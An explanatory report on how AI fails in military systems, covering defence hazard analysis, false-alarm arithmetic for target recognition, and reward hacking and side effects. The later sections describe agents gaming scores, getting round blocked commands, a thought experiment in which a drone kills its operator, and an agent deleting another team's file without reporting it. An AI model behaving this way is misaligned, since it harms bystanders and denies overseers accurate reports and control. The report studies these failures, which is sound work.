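# How AI fails in military systems, and what developers and defence institutions are advised to do about it

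## The systems in use and the ways they can fail

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that once needed human perception or judgement, such as spotting a tank in a video feed, flying an aircraft, ranking targets or drafting a report. Most of it now uses machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by engineers. Software made this way can outperform people at a task and still fail at it in ways that older software does not. AI researchers drew up a list of such failures in 2016, and by 2018 writers on defence were applying the list to armed forces.

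### Four kinds of system

Image-recognition software picks out objects such as vehicles or buildings in images from a camera or other sensor. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace builds it into the Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile that can lock on to a stationary target without its operator in an emergency. Its algorithm learned from more than 800,000 frames of target images. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military systems, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) calculate that these frames would last about four to nine hours if played at ordinary film or computer speeds, and they doubt that so little is enough for a weapon. The number of frames is not enough to judge this, because much depends on how many different vehicles, backgrounds and kinds of weather they cover.

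Autonomous vehicles and weapons steer themselves, and some also select and attack targets, without a person giving each command. The US Air Force is buying jet drones called Collaborative Combat Aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 it awarded production contracts for the first of them and for their autonomy software (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). In a later test, the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed one of the two prototype designs from the air (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). The other design has since fired an air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert, though the target was digital (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

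A decision-support system analyses information and recommends targets or courses of action to a person who decides. The best-known is the US company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merges intelligence from many sources and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that its users in the US Department of Defense rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. The department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited it with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the conflict with Iran, or about 340 a day. That figure doesn't show how many of the targets were the right ones. Poland has since signed a contract for the same software (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

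General-purpose models are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that people can use for many tasks. The department offers its staff three of them (Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok) through a portal called GenAI.mil. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) explained that the portal is cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. Staff use ChatGPT there mostly for planning, policy, logistics and administration. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that an official had told a conference that 1.7 million people had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day later, gave a higher figure in its headline that is hard to reconcile with the official's. Staff have also used the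 portal to build some 100,000 agents, which are models that take actions through tools, over many steps, with little supervision. Officials plan to put the most advanced models on secret and top-secret networks too.

One product may belong to several of these kinds. For example, Palantir's MetaConstellation uses image recognition to find vehicles in satellite pictures and language software to read intercepted messages. An officer can then ask about the results in plain English.

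### How a learning system differs from ordinary software

In early AI programs, called expert systems, programmers wrote each instruction, such as what to do when a sensor gives a certain reading. This method fails when nobody can state the rule. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz give an example in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a primer for policymakers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A small child can tell an apple from a tomato, but a programmer would struggle to write down how, because both are round, red and shiny with a green stem.

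A learning system avoids this problem by using examples. Engineers collect images and label each one. A neural network takes in the pixels as numbers and passes them through layers of simple units. The units combine the numbers according to weights, which are the adjustable strengths of the connections between units. At first the weights are arbitrary, so the network's answers are too. After each batch of images, the training procedure compares the answers with the labels and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the answers are good enough. Training takes a lot of data. ImageNet, a public collection that researchers use for training, holds over 14 million labelled images.

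Other systems are trained by reinforcement learning. The system acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a score, called a reward, instead of being shown right answers. Training makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. Researchers taught programs to play Atari video games this way, using the game's score as the reward. The German firm Helsing used the same method for Centaur, software that flew a Gripen E fighter in mock combat against a piloted one, with a human aboard to supervise. General-purpose models mostly start by learning to predict the next fragment of text in a vast body of writing, and developers then train them further, partly with reward.

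When a program made of written rules misbehaves, an engineer can usually trace the error to a rule or a clash between rules. Engineers can't do this with a trained network. They can print out every weight, which is the strength of a connection in the network, but what the network has learned about school buses is spread across many weights, and the printout doesn't list features such as length, colour or number of windows. The network may label a bus correctly while nobody can tell which features led to the label.

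Testing does not fully make up for this. In *AI Accidents*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Arnold and Toner (2021) point out that engineers could often test older automated systems exhaustively or analyse them mathematically, whereas each action of a modern system involves millions or billions of calculations. Checking a sample of its decisions shows how such a system behaves on average, but not how it behaves in extreme cases. Still, modern systems differ from ordinary software in degree, not in kind. CNAS gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose comparatively simple algorithms made 4 million erroneous trades in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost it $460 million.

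### Reliability, safety, security and alignment

People often confuse reliability, safety, security and alignment. Reliability is how consistently a system does its job within its operating envelope, the stated conditions (place, weather, sensors, enemy behaviour) in which its makers have shown that it works. Safety is freedom from harm not caused by an enemy, and security is protection from harm that an enemy causes. Alignment means that a system pursues what its developers or operators intend, and misalignment means that it does not. A drone that reaches its coordinates every time is reliable, but it is not safe if its route crosses a civil air corridor.

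Arnold and Toner sort failures differently, by what has gone wrong:

- In a failure of robustness, abnormal or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction.
- In a failure of specification, the system is trying to achieve something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended.
- In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

Their invented scenarios show that the first class includes both accidents and attacks. In one, a missile-defence system mistakes an unusual glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches and fires interceptors, which Chinese commanders take for an attack. In another, insurgents steal the code of a targeting system and work out which painted patterns it will read as "enemy" and which as "non-enemy". They paint the "enemy" patterns on school buses and the "non-enemy" patterns on their own vehicles,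 and American analysts order strikes on the buses. In both scenarios, the software misreads an input unlike those it learned from. Better training data might fix the first problem, but an opponent will look for a new pattern as soon as the old one stops working.

In a specification failure, a system meets its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. CNAS gives the example of a system that defends a network against malicious software. It might learn that people are a main source of infection and lock them out, or it might take a computer offline so that nothing could infect it.

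Assurance fails as often because of people as because of machines. Operators come to trust a system that has worked well, stop watching it closely, and hesitate to step in even when something looks wrong. Poor displays make this worse, and investigators have blamed them for collisions of US Navy ships.

The more specialised terms of the field fit into the three classes as follows.

| Class | Term | Meaning |
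|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Distribution shift | A difference between the data of training or testing and what the system meets in use |
| Robustness | Brittleness | A sharp loss of performance when conditions differ from those of training |
| Robustness | Adversarial input | An input that an opponent has altered so that a model misreads it |
| Robustness | Data poisoning | Corrupting training data so that the model learns something harmful |
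| Robustness | Backdoor | Hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present |
| Specification | Reward hacking | Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend |
| Specification | Negative side effect | Harm to something the objective left out, done while pursuing the objective |
| Assurance | Automation bias | People's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough |

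These categories do not fit perfectly. Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it later, resembles a specification failure. However, it can occur even when the designers wrote the objective correctly, and the fault appears only when conditions change. "Assurance" is also an awkward label, because engineers more often use it to mean the evidence and argument that a system is safe and effective enough for a stated use.

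### Where these ideas came from

Arnold and Toner took their three classes from the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, describes several of the failures. The researchers wanted to move the discussion of accidents away from imagined superintelligent machines and towards faults that anyone could study in existing methods. They argued that a designer may write down the wrong objective, have the right one but lack the resources to check the system against it often, or have the right one but train the system on too little or badly chosen data.

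"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, illustrates five problems with an office-cleaning robot. The robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it (a negative side effect), or switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It cannot ask people about every stray object before throwing it out. While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket. It also carries habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distribution shift). The paper hardly discusses war, and it assumes that systems which only make recommendations, such as speech software, can do relatively little harm. That assumption suits military systems poorly, because a targeting system's recommendation can lead to an air strike.

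Scharre and Horowitz's June 2018 primer introduced national-security readers to reward hacking and side effects. Its description of all existing AI as narrow, meaning competent in a single domain, is now out of date, because the models on GenAI.mil are competent in more than one.

Two months later Eckersley (2018), in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, addressed the defence community directly. He wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, shortly after protests by Google's staff had led the company to give up its work on Project Maven, the drone programme from which the Maven Smart System takes its name. He set out four dangers:

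1. Opponents can easily fool or subvert machine learning. Researchers had put markings on a model turtle that made image-recognition software label it a rifle. Such software also behaves unpredictably when it meets an object absent from its training, and it is poor at estimating its own certainty.
2. AI runs on computers that attackers can break into. Where no human is near a weapon, its owners may take longer to notice that an enemy controls it, and an attacker who can seize one drone may be able to seize every drone that shares its code.
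3. Reinforcement learning produces unpredictable behaviour, because systems follow the literal objective and can act very badly in conditions they did not train for.
4. Automated systems on opposing sides may react to one another and start or widen a conflict that nobody chose. Eckersley compared this with the stock-market crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms amplified one trader's actions. Markets can generally recover from such a cascade, he noted, and a chain of automated weapons fire may leave nothing to recover.

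He concluded that armed forces should keep machine learning out of target selection and most command roles for now, but Maven's growth shows that they have not.

### Why war makes failure likelier or costlier

Every user of AI faces some of these problems, but war makes them worse, partly because its conditions are rare. CNAS observes that armed forces cannot simulate war realistically, so a system may carry a bias from its training that nobody discovers until combat. The data are scarce for the same reason, and they are also skewed. Wood and colleagues give the example of software that predicts when equipment needs maintenance. The worst failures often destroy the aircraft along with its records, so the software learns least about those failures.

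Enemies deliberately look for the odd inputs that a civilian system may meet by chance. Camouflage and decoys are ordinary practice in war, and an opponent who finds an input that defeats a system can use it repeatedly. Speed also leaves less time to correct errors, and deaths cannot be reversed. In missile defence, a delay of seconds can decide whether an interceptor hits, which is a reason to let software that can act in microseconds fire without waiting for a person.

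Arnold and Toner say accidents are more likely when competition tempts institutions to skimp on testing and training, when users are untrained, and when one model is used in many places at once. The US figures suggest that the last two conditions deserve attention. Before GenAI.mil launched, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, according to the official account that Harper reported. Within a year of the launch, the number had passed 1.7 million. These figures don't show that users lack training, but few institutions could train so many people well in so short a time.

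### Whether "military AI" is one subject

Wood and colleagues argue that people debating military AI should name the system they mean, because "AI" covers so many techniques and uses that a criticism of one system often fails to hold for another. Racial bias is a serious concern with face-recognition software but hardly a concern with a program that transcribes and translates radio traffic, which may instead misread a local dialect. A missile that picks its final target within limits set by its operator mainly raises the question of whether it works reliably. Software that nominates people as targets raises the same question, and also whether officers will let it make judgements they ought to make themselves. A tool that only searches the Department of Defense's own regulations, such as GAMECHANGER, raises few concerns. Eckersley made a similar point in 2018, when he compared AI to computers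 or the internet and denied that it was a type of weapon.

The objection is sound as a rule for weighing evidence. A laboratory finding about reward hacking in a game-playing program is weak evidence about an image classifier that learned from labelled pictures and never received a reward, and a model's good record in office work is no reason to trust it with targets. Some findings still carry over. Wood and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some features of training are common to several techniques, and any system that learned from data, whether it guides a missile or schedules repairs, can meet conditions its data did not cover. How much harm results depends on the system's task.

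## Deciding whether AI should do the task

Because the harm from a failure depends so much on the task, the first decision in any project is whether to give the task to a learning system at all. Engineers approach such decisions through hazard analysis, listing the ways a system could cause harm and estimating how bad and how likely each one is. The US Department of Defense already has a standard for this, *System Safety* (2012), also known as MIL-STD-882E, which covers any defence system, including software, when a contract calls for it. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page for defence equipment buyers, the department revised the standard in September 2023, and assessors must also apply it to AI and autonomy.

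### A procedure for the decision

With one question added, about the people or software doing the job now, the procedure comes down to six steps.

1. State the task, including the place, the sensors and what happens after the software gives its answer.
2. List the hazards.
3. Estimate the severity and likelihood of each.
4. Ask whether someone could notice an error and reverse it in time.
5. Compare the system with whoever or whatever does the job now.
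6. Accept the use, restrict it or refuse it.

The list of hazards should include failures to act. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) examined AI aids for air and missile defence in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, a master's project at the US Naval Postgraduate School. They divided an engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and checking whether the target was destroyed, and looked for failures at each stage. For a ship defending itself, they traced how poor training data could let a hostile missile through or lead to an attack on someone who was not hostile. In their ballistic-missile scenario, operators may distrust software that works, a hazard that is easy to overlook.

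The Department of Defense sorts mishaps into four categories of severity. The worst, "catastrophic", starts at one death or a loss of $10 million. Likelihood runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A table combines severity and likelihood into a level of risk. A mishap that could kill someone is high risk if it will probably happen at some point in the equipment's life, and medium risk if it is improbable. Because no category is worse than "catastrophic", a fatal training accident and an accidental war would get the same severity rating. Programmes can get approval to use their own scale, and a programme whose software could start a war would need to.

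In the standard, the department accepts that engineers cannot estimate a program's chance of failure from past records, as they can for hardware. Instead, they rate how much control the program has. Software gets the top rating if it controls dangerous hardware and nobody would have a chance to detect an error and step in. It gets a lower rating if an independent safeguard would have time to work, and usually a lower one still if it only informs an operator's decision. The rating and the severity together determine how much checking the software needs. At the most demanding level, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Analysing the code reveals less about a neural network, because its behaviour depends mostly on its weights.

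The standard ranks the remedies for a risk that is too high. The first is to design the hazard out, followed by changing the design to reduce it, adding engineered safeguards and adding warning devices. Procedures and training come last, and the department advises against relying on them alone where a mishap could kill. This matters for AI because having an operator check every alarm is a procedure. An official with the right authority must then accept any remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. If that risk is serious or high, a representative of the units that will use the system must also agree, but civilians who live near a target have no such representative.

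### A worked example: finding missile launchers

Suppose a drone films 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. A recogniser finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The software is right about 95% of the vehicles, but only 95 of its 590 alarms are correct, or 16%. This is because launchers are rare. Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when it applies to 9,900 vehicles. If *p* is the share of vehicles that are launchers, *d* the share of launchers that the software finds and *f* the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, then:

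share of alarms that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In a test with equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, 95% of the same software's alarms would be correct. A manufacturer could report that figure honestly and still mislead a buyer who expects launchers to be rare.

For 90% of the alarms to be right, there could be only about ten false alarms alongside the 95 true ones, so the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Engineers can lower the rate by making the software flag a vehicle only when its score is very high, but it will then miss more launchers. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 90 true alarms and 25 false ones, so 78% would be right. This assumes that the second check's mistakes are independent of the first's, which is unlikely if both use the same picture.

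Loss and Johnson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, considered whether image recognition could find an enemy's mobile nuclear launchers and concluded that technical limits prevented it. According to a summary in War on the Rocks, one reason was that there were few pictures of launchers for training software to distinguish them from commercial trucks.

Whether 16% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. One possible use is cueing, or pointing an analyst to images that deserve a closer look. The analyst then examines 590 vehicles instead of 10,000, which at a minute each takes about ten hours instead of 167. A false alarm wastes a minute, but the five missed launchers are a greater worry because nobody will look at them again.

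If the same software fired at whatever it flagged, it would attack 495 vehicles that were not launchers, and nobody could undo the strikes. By the department's definitions, the severity would be catastrophic, the likelihood frequent and the risk high. A sensible official would refuse this use but let the software cue analysts, with restrictions, for example that they have other sources to check against and enough time to do so. Enough time is harder to guarantee. If all 590 alarms came within an hour, a lone analyst would have about six seconds to check each one, and the result would differ little from letting the software fire.

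The target of 90% is a value judgement. It would suit a commander who thinks hitting a truck by mistake is nine times as bad as letting a launcher escape, since at 90% there are nine correct alarms for each false one. Someone who thinks it a hundred times as bad would need about 99%. Engineers can measure the error rates, but not how much worse one mistake is than the other.

### The case for caution

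The kill chain is the military term for the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Eckersley advised armed forces to start using AI outside it, in logistics, equipment design, fault diagnosis and repair, and defensive cybersecurity, where people can usually recover from failures. In 2016, for example, malicious software called Mirai took over home routers and video equipment and used them to knock major internet services offline, but each outage lasted only about two hours. Eckersley might have objected even to the cueing system, because he also warned against putting commanders in situations where an algorithm's recommendations effectively determine their choices.

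How close a use is to the kill chain is only a rough guide to its danger, however. Maintenance software that passes a cracked part can bring down an aircraft, while a false alarm does little harm if an analyst has time to check it. A better test of each use is whether people could catch and correct a mistake.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue more broadly that military AI is being held to weaker standards than nuclear power and other technologies that can kill when they fail. Both are researchers at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped to build the first atomic bombs and later founded much of modern risk analysis. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society will bear, and a risk threshold is the level above which someone must act to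 reduce it. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk of everyday life, and a design target of one in 100 million. He thought engineers should measure risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept.

Safety engineers turn such thresholds into requirements. One common scale has four levels, based on how often a safety function may fail when needed. The lowest level allows failure 1% to 10% of the time, and the highest allows 0.001% to 0.01%. If the recogniser were the only thing preventing a strike on an ordinary truck, its 5% error rate would put it in the lowest level. Even if its error rate fell fiftyfold, it would be only about halfway up the scale.

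According to Khlaaf and Myers West, no government or international body has agreed on thresholds like these for AI, and AI companies have used their own terms instead. To a safety engineer, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Companies have used the same term for broad claims, such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without specifying a number or a setting. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that the familiar words will lead officials to believe a system meets military standards. They also reject the argument that a race with China excuses lower standards, because Starr wanted strict limits even during a nuclear arms race.

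Khlaaf and Myers West make a good case that the companies' methods are looser than those of safety engineering. But they do not compare the measured failure rate of any fielded military system with a threshold, so they have not shown how much more dangerous the systems are. Starr's figures are also hard to apply to combat, since they concern people living near a power station in peacetime. A crew under missile attack already faces a far greater risk and might reasonably accept imperfect software that lowers it. Khlaaf and Myers West concede that agreeing on thresholds can take years or decades, and armed forces will make many decisions about AI before then.

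### The case for speed

One argument for moving quickly is that if a system would stop more incoming missiles or keep soldiers out of danger, people will die while it waits for approval. Even some who want tighter limits accept that autonomy has benefits. In an April 2026 paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called for a law to keep people involved in decisions to kill, but it also listed three advantages of autonomy: AI can sort through more sensor data than any human team, it shortens the time between seeing something and acting on it, and it allows a drone to carry on after an enemy has jammed its link to the operator.

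Opponents are also adopting AI, so a military that holds back may have to fight one that uses it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists systems from China, Iran and Russia. One is Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and reportedly uses AI to choose targets. Russian forces have used it widely in Ukraine.

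People make mistakes too. ARI recounts that before Project Maven, US analysts had more drone video than they could review. Software that misses 5% of launchers may be much better than analysts who leave much of the footage unwatched.

Finally, nobody can fully simulate a war, so some faults will appear only in the field, and a force that starts using AI early will find and fix them sooner. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made this argument in a strategy that the Department of Defense issued in January 2026 under the name Department of War (2026). He called for giving operators AI and collecting their feedback within days. He also told senior leaders that moving too slowly is riskier than using AI with "imperfect alignment". According to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), Emil Michael, one of Hegseth's senior officials, holds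 that the department has long used too little AI.

Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk, and he applied the judgement to both office software and battle management. It is easy to defend for a tool that drafts reports, because starting late has drawbacks and users can discard a bad draft, but much harder to defend for software that fires weapons.

### What the two sides dispute

Both sides want systems that work, and much of their disagreement is about facts that someone could check for a given system. One is how much harm a delay would do. To estimate that, officials would need to know how many people the present method harms or fails to protect each month, how many of them the new system would save, and how long the extra checks would take. Three months of testing is a short time for software that will be used for ten years, but it could be too long in a war that may be over in three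 months. The fact that a rival has a system is little evidence of how much harm waiting would do. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that outsiders struggle to verify claims about military AI, partly because developers have hidden how much of the work people do. They add that a rushed system can itself be a weakness, because commercial models give an enemy new ways to attack.

The two sides also differ over whether people can notice and reverse errors. Hegseth expects failure to speed up learning, but people can learn from a failure only if they find out about it. A clerk may spot a wrong figure in a report, while a unit may never learn that it struck the wrong truck. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that such errors can be hard to detect, and that repeatedly adjusting a system to suit one region can make it perform worse in others. They also fear that the wish to test weapons in real combat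 could lead governments into conflict.

Whether AI should do the task depends on how much time there is between an alarm and an irreversible act, what other information the operator has, and how often units go back to check what they hit. When a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in the Iraq war, its operator had less than ten seconds to decide, according to ARI. The group also observes that a lost radio link is the strongest reason for autonomy, but it also means nobody can call the weapon back.

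The last dispute is over whether human performance is a fair standard for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say it is not, partly because AI's failures differ unpredictably from human ones. Their objection is serious, since all copies of a recogniser will make the same mistake, unlike a group of analysts. But an institution that ignored human performance might reject software that would harm fewer people than the present method does. It makes more sense to compare the software with people to decide whether it would be an improvement, and also to set a fixed threshold to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

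A fair comparison counts both missed launchers and false alarms, for the software and for human analysts, on the same images and under the same time pressure. Suppose the analysts find only 80 of the 100 launchers but wrongly flag just 1% of the other vehicles. They would raise 99 false alarms, and 45% of their alarms would be right. They would miss more launchers than the software but wrongly flag far fewer trucks, so the software might be better suited to searching and the analysts to deciding whether to strike. A unit could collect such figures by running the software alongside its analysts without acting on its alarms, although proving that failures are very rare would take many more trials. Such a trial also wouldn't show how an enemy would respond, since an opponent has little reason to fool a system whose alarms nobody acts on.

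## Setting the objective: reward hacking and negative side effects

Developers of a learning system have to turn its task into something that a training procedure can measure. A commander can tell an officer to keep a network free of malware and trust the officer to realise that people still need to use the network. But a training procedure works with a number, and whatever the number leaves out has no effect on what the system learns. Reward hacking and negative side effects both start from such omissions.

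### Why the score and the goal come apart

The score is the reward, *R*. The true utility, *U*, is how good a result is, counting everything the designers care about. Designers can seldom write *U* down, so they train on *R* as a proxy. They often use a proxy even when they know exactly what success is. Booth, Knox and colleagues explain that an exact measure of a task may give 1 for success and 0 for anything else, which is hard to learn from. An untrained program almost never succeeds, so it gets almost all zeros, which don't show which actions were nearly right. Experts therefore write a reward that gives points more often, usually by trial and error.

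A policy is a system's way of choosing an action in each situation. Training searches for the policy with the highest *R*. Reward hacking happens when the search finds a policy *h* that scores more than the intended policy *p* but serves the designers worse:

*R*(*h*) > *R*(*p*) and *U*(*h*) < *U*(*p*)

A sensible proxy rises and falls with *U* in most ordinary cases, which is why designers choose it. But the search keeps whichever policy scores highest, even if it is a rare one for which the proxy is wrong, and a more powerful search is more likely to find such a policy. Goodhart's law, a saying from economics, describes a similar effect in people: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

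To define a side effect, describe the world as a list of variables *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, such as the number of infected machines or the number of people who can log in. In a simple case the reward is a weighted sum of them:

*R* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

A negative side effect is a harmful change in a variable that affects *U* but has zero weight in *R*, so damage to it never lowers the score. Amodei and colleagues point out that a system may therefore cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task. They expect unplanned changes to be harmful on average, because people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In war, that assumption is reasonable for a hospital's power supply but not for an enemy's minefield.

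Reward hacking and negative side effects both come from a wrong objective, which Amodei and colleagues argue leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the objective is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it.

Software that only labels images has a milder form of the problem, because it can't act on the world to raise its score. Its designers still choose an objective when they decide how heavily to penalize a missed launcher relative to a wrongly flagged truck during training.

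### A worked example: defending a server

CNAS's example of a system that defends a network shows how both failures arise. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent earns 1 point for every hour a server is free of malware. If the agent patches the server by installing updates that close security holes, a little malware still gets through and takes an hour a day to remove, so the agent earns 23 points a day. If it takes the server offline, nothing can infect the server and the agent earns 24. Training favours the higher score however small the margin, so it favours taking the server offline.

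The designers notice and subtract 2 points for every hour offline. Taking the server offline now earns 24 − 48 = −24. The agent then learns to lock out every user, because users bring in most of the malware. The server stays on and clean, and the agent earns 24 again.

Suppose the designers also subtract 2 points for every hour that users are locked out. They have not considered a policy of switching off the malware scanner. If the score depends on the scanner's reports, a server without a scanner counts as clean 24 hours a day.

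| Policy | Original score | With offline penalty | With lockout penalty too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the server | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Take it offline | 24 | −24 | −24 |
| Lock out every user | 24 | 24 | −24 |
| Switch off the scanner | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Taking the server offline is reward hacking, because the agent gets its points for protecting a server that no longer does anything. Locking out the users is a negative side effect, because the server is running and clean but users lose access, which has no weight in the score. CNAS also classifies the two actions this way. The line between them is not sharp, since an owner could fairly call the lockout a loophole too, and taking the server offline also deprives people of a service. The distinction is most useful for choosing a remedy. Designers can address a side effect by giving weight to something they left out, whereas a hack requires a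 better measure of what they meant to reward. Switching off the scanner is purely a hack, since nobody loses access and the number no longer tracks malware.

Each penalty lowers the score of one policy and doesn't change the others. Adding penalties works only if the intended policy ends up scoring higher than every other policy that training could find, and the designers can't list all of those policies. A penalty may also have its own loophole. If it applies only when *every* user is locked out, the agent can avoid it by leaving one account open.

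Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) argue more strongly, in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, that a learner prevented from reward hacking will always get a lower reward. That is true whenever the hack was the highest-scoring policy, which is usually why training settled on it. Training therefore keeps pushing the learner towards the next loophole. Something like this has happened in practice. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions that developers of the Chinese model Qwen blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and that agents tried to get round the block with other commands.

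### Demonstrated cases, and stories that are not

The best-known case of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that OpenAI used to train an agent. Most people understand the aim as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent learned to steer in tight loops through targets that kept reappearing in the middle of the course. According to CNAS, this earned it more points than it could have got by completing the race.

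Google DeepMind (2020) treats the boat example as a failure of reward shaping, which means rewarding a system for steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it. These extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that designers give every position a value, such as the distance already covered, and reward the system only for changes in that value. A boat that circles back to where it started then loses what it gained. The method is sound, but designers have to know what progress looks like, and progress is much harder to measure in a campaign against insurgents than along a race course.

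In another experiment, OpenAI trained a robot to grasp an object using the judgements of people watching it instead of a formula. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. Human approval was the proxy, and it failed because the evaluators could see only what the camera showed. A military decision-support system trained on officers' ratings of its advice could similarly learn to produce plans that look convincing on a screen.

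Side effects are harder to demonstrate, because someone has to show that pursuing the objective caused the harm. CNAS cites independent researchers who believed that YouTube's recommendation software was maximising viewing time. They claimed it had learned that inflammatory videos keep people watching, and so steered viewers towards extremist ones. CNAS qualifies this claim with "if true", but if it is, software that only made recommendations did harm on a large scale.

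Documented military cases are scarce. The closest in CNAS's list is a program that developed rules for fighting in a naval strategy game. Its top-scoring rule had come to assign itself the credit for other rules. This was reward hacking, but it corrupted the program's record of which tactics worked and did not make any simulated ship behave strangely.

One dramatic story that is often told as a real test was only a thought experiment. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then head of AI test and operations for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator, who sometimes refused it permission to strike. After it was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton later said he had misspoken, and the Air Force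 had never run such a simulation.

The thought experiment has the same structure as the server example, in that a penalty closes one loophole but leaves another open. It does not show whether a drone would behave this way, or how often. For a drone to learn this behaviour, the simulator would have to let it destroy the operator and the tower, and the designers would have to give points for unapproved strikes. Giving points only for approved strikes would remove the advantage of killing the operator, but it would also reward the drone for whatever gets approval, which brings back the problem of the robot hand.

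Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describe another invented case, in which a weapon must reduce enemy presence, measured by the amount of gunfire its microphones detect. It attacks building sites and firework displays because they are loud. The example shows how a reasonable measure could go wrong, but it does not separate two possible faults. If the weapon mistakes fireworks for gunfire, its recognition software has failed. It is reward hacking only if the weapon attacks them because less noise improves its score. Colijn and Podar conclude that people cannot reliably control autonomous weapons, but scenarios of this kind are not enough to support such a general claim.

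### How often current models do it

Much better evidence exists for agents built on general-purpose models, which armed forces are now adopting in large numbers. The AI security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios are meant to be ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that they cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. An agent counted as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that undermined it, or crossed a boundary it should have respected.

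| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking, but by the definitions above it is closer to a negative side effect. The percentages therefore cover both failures.

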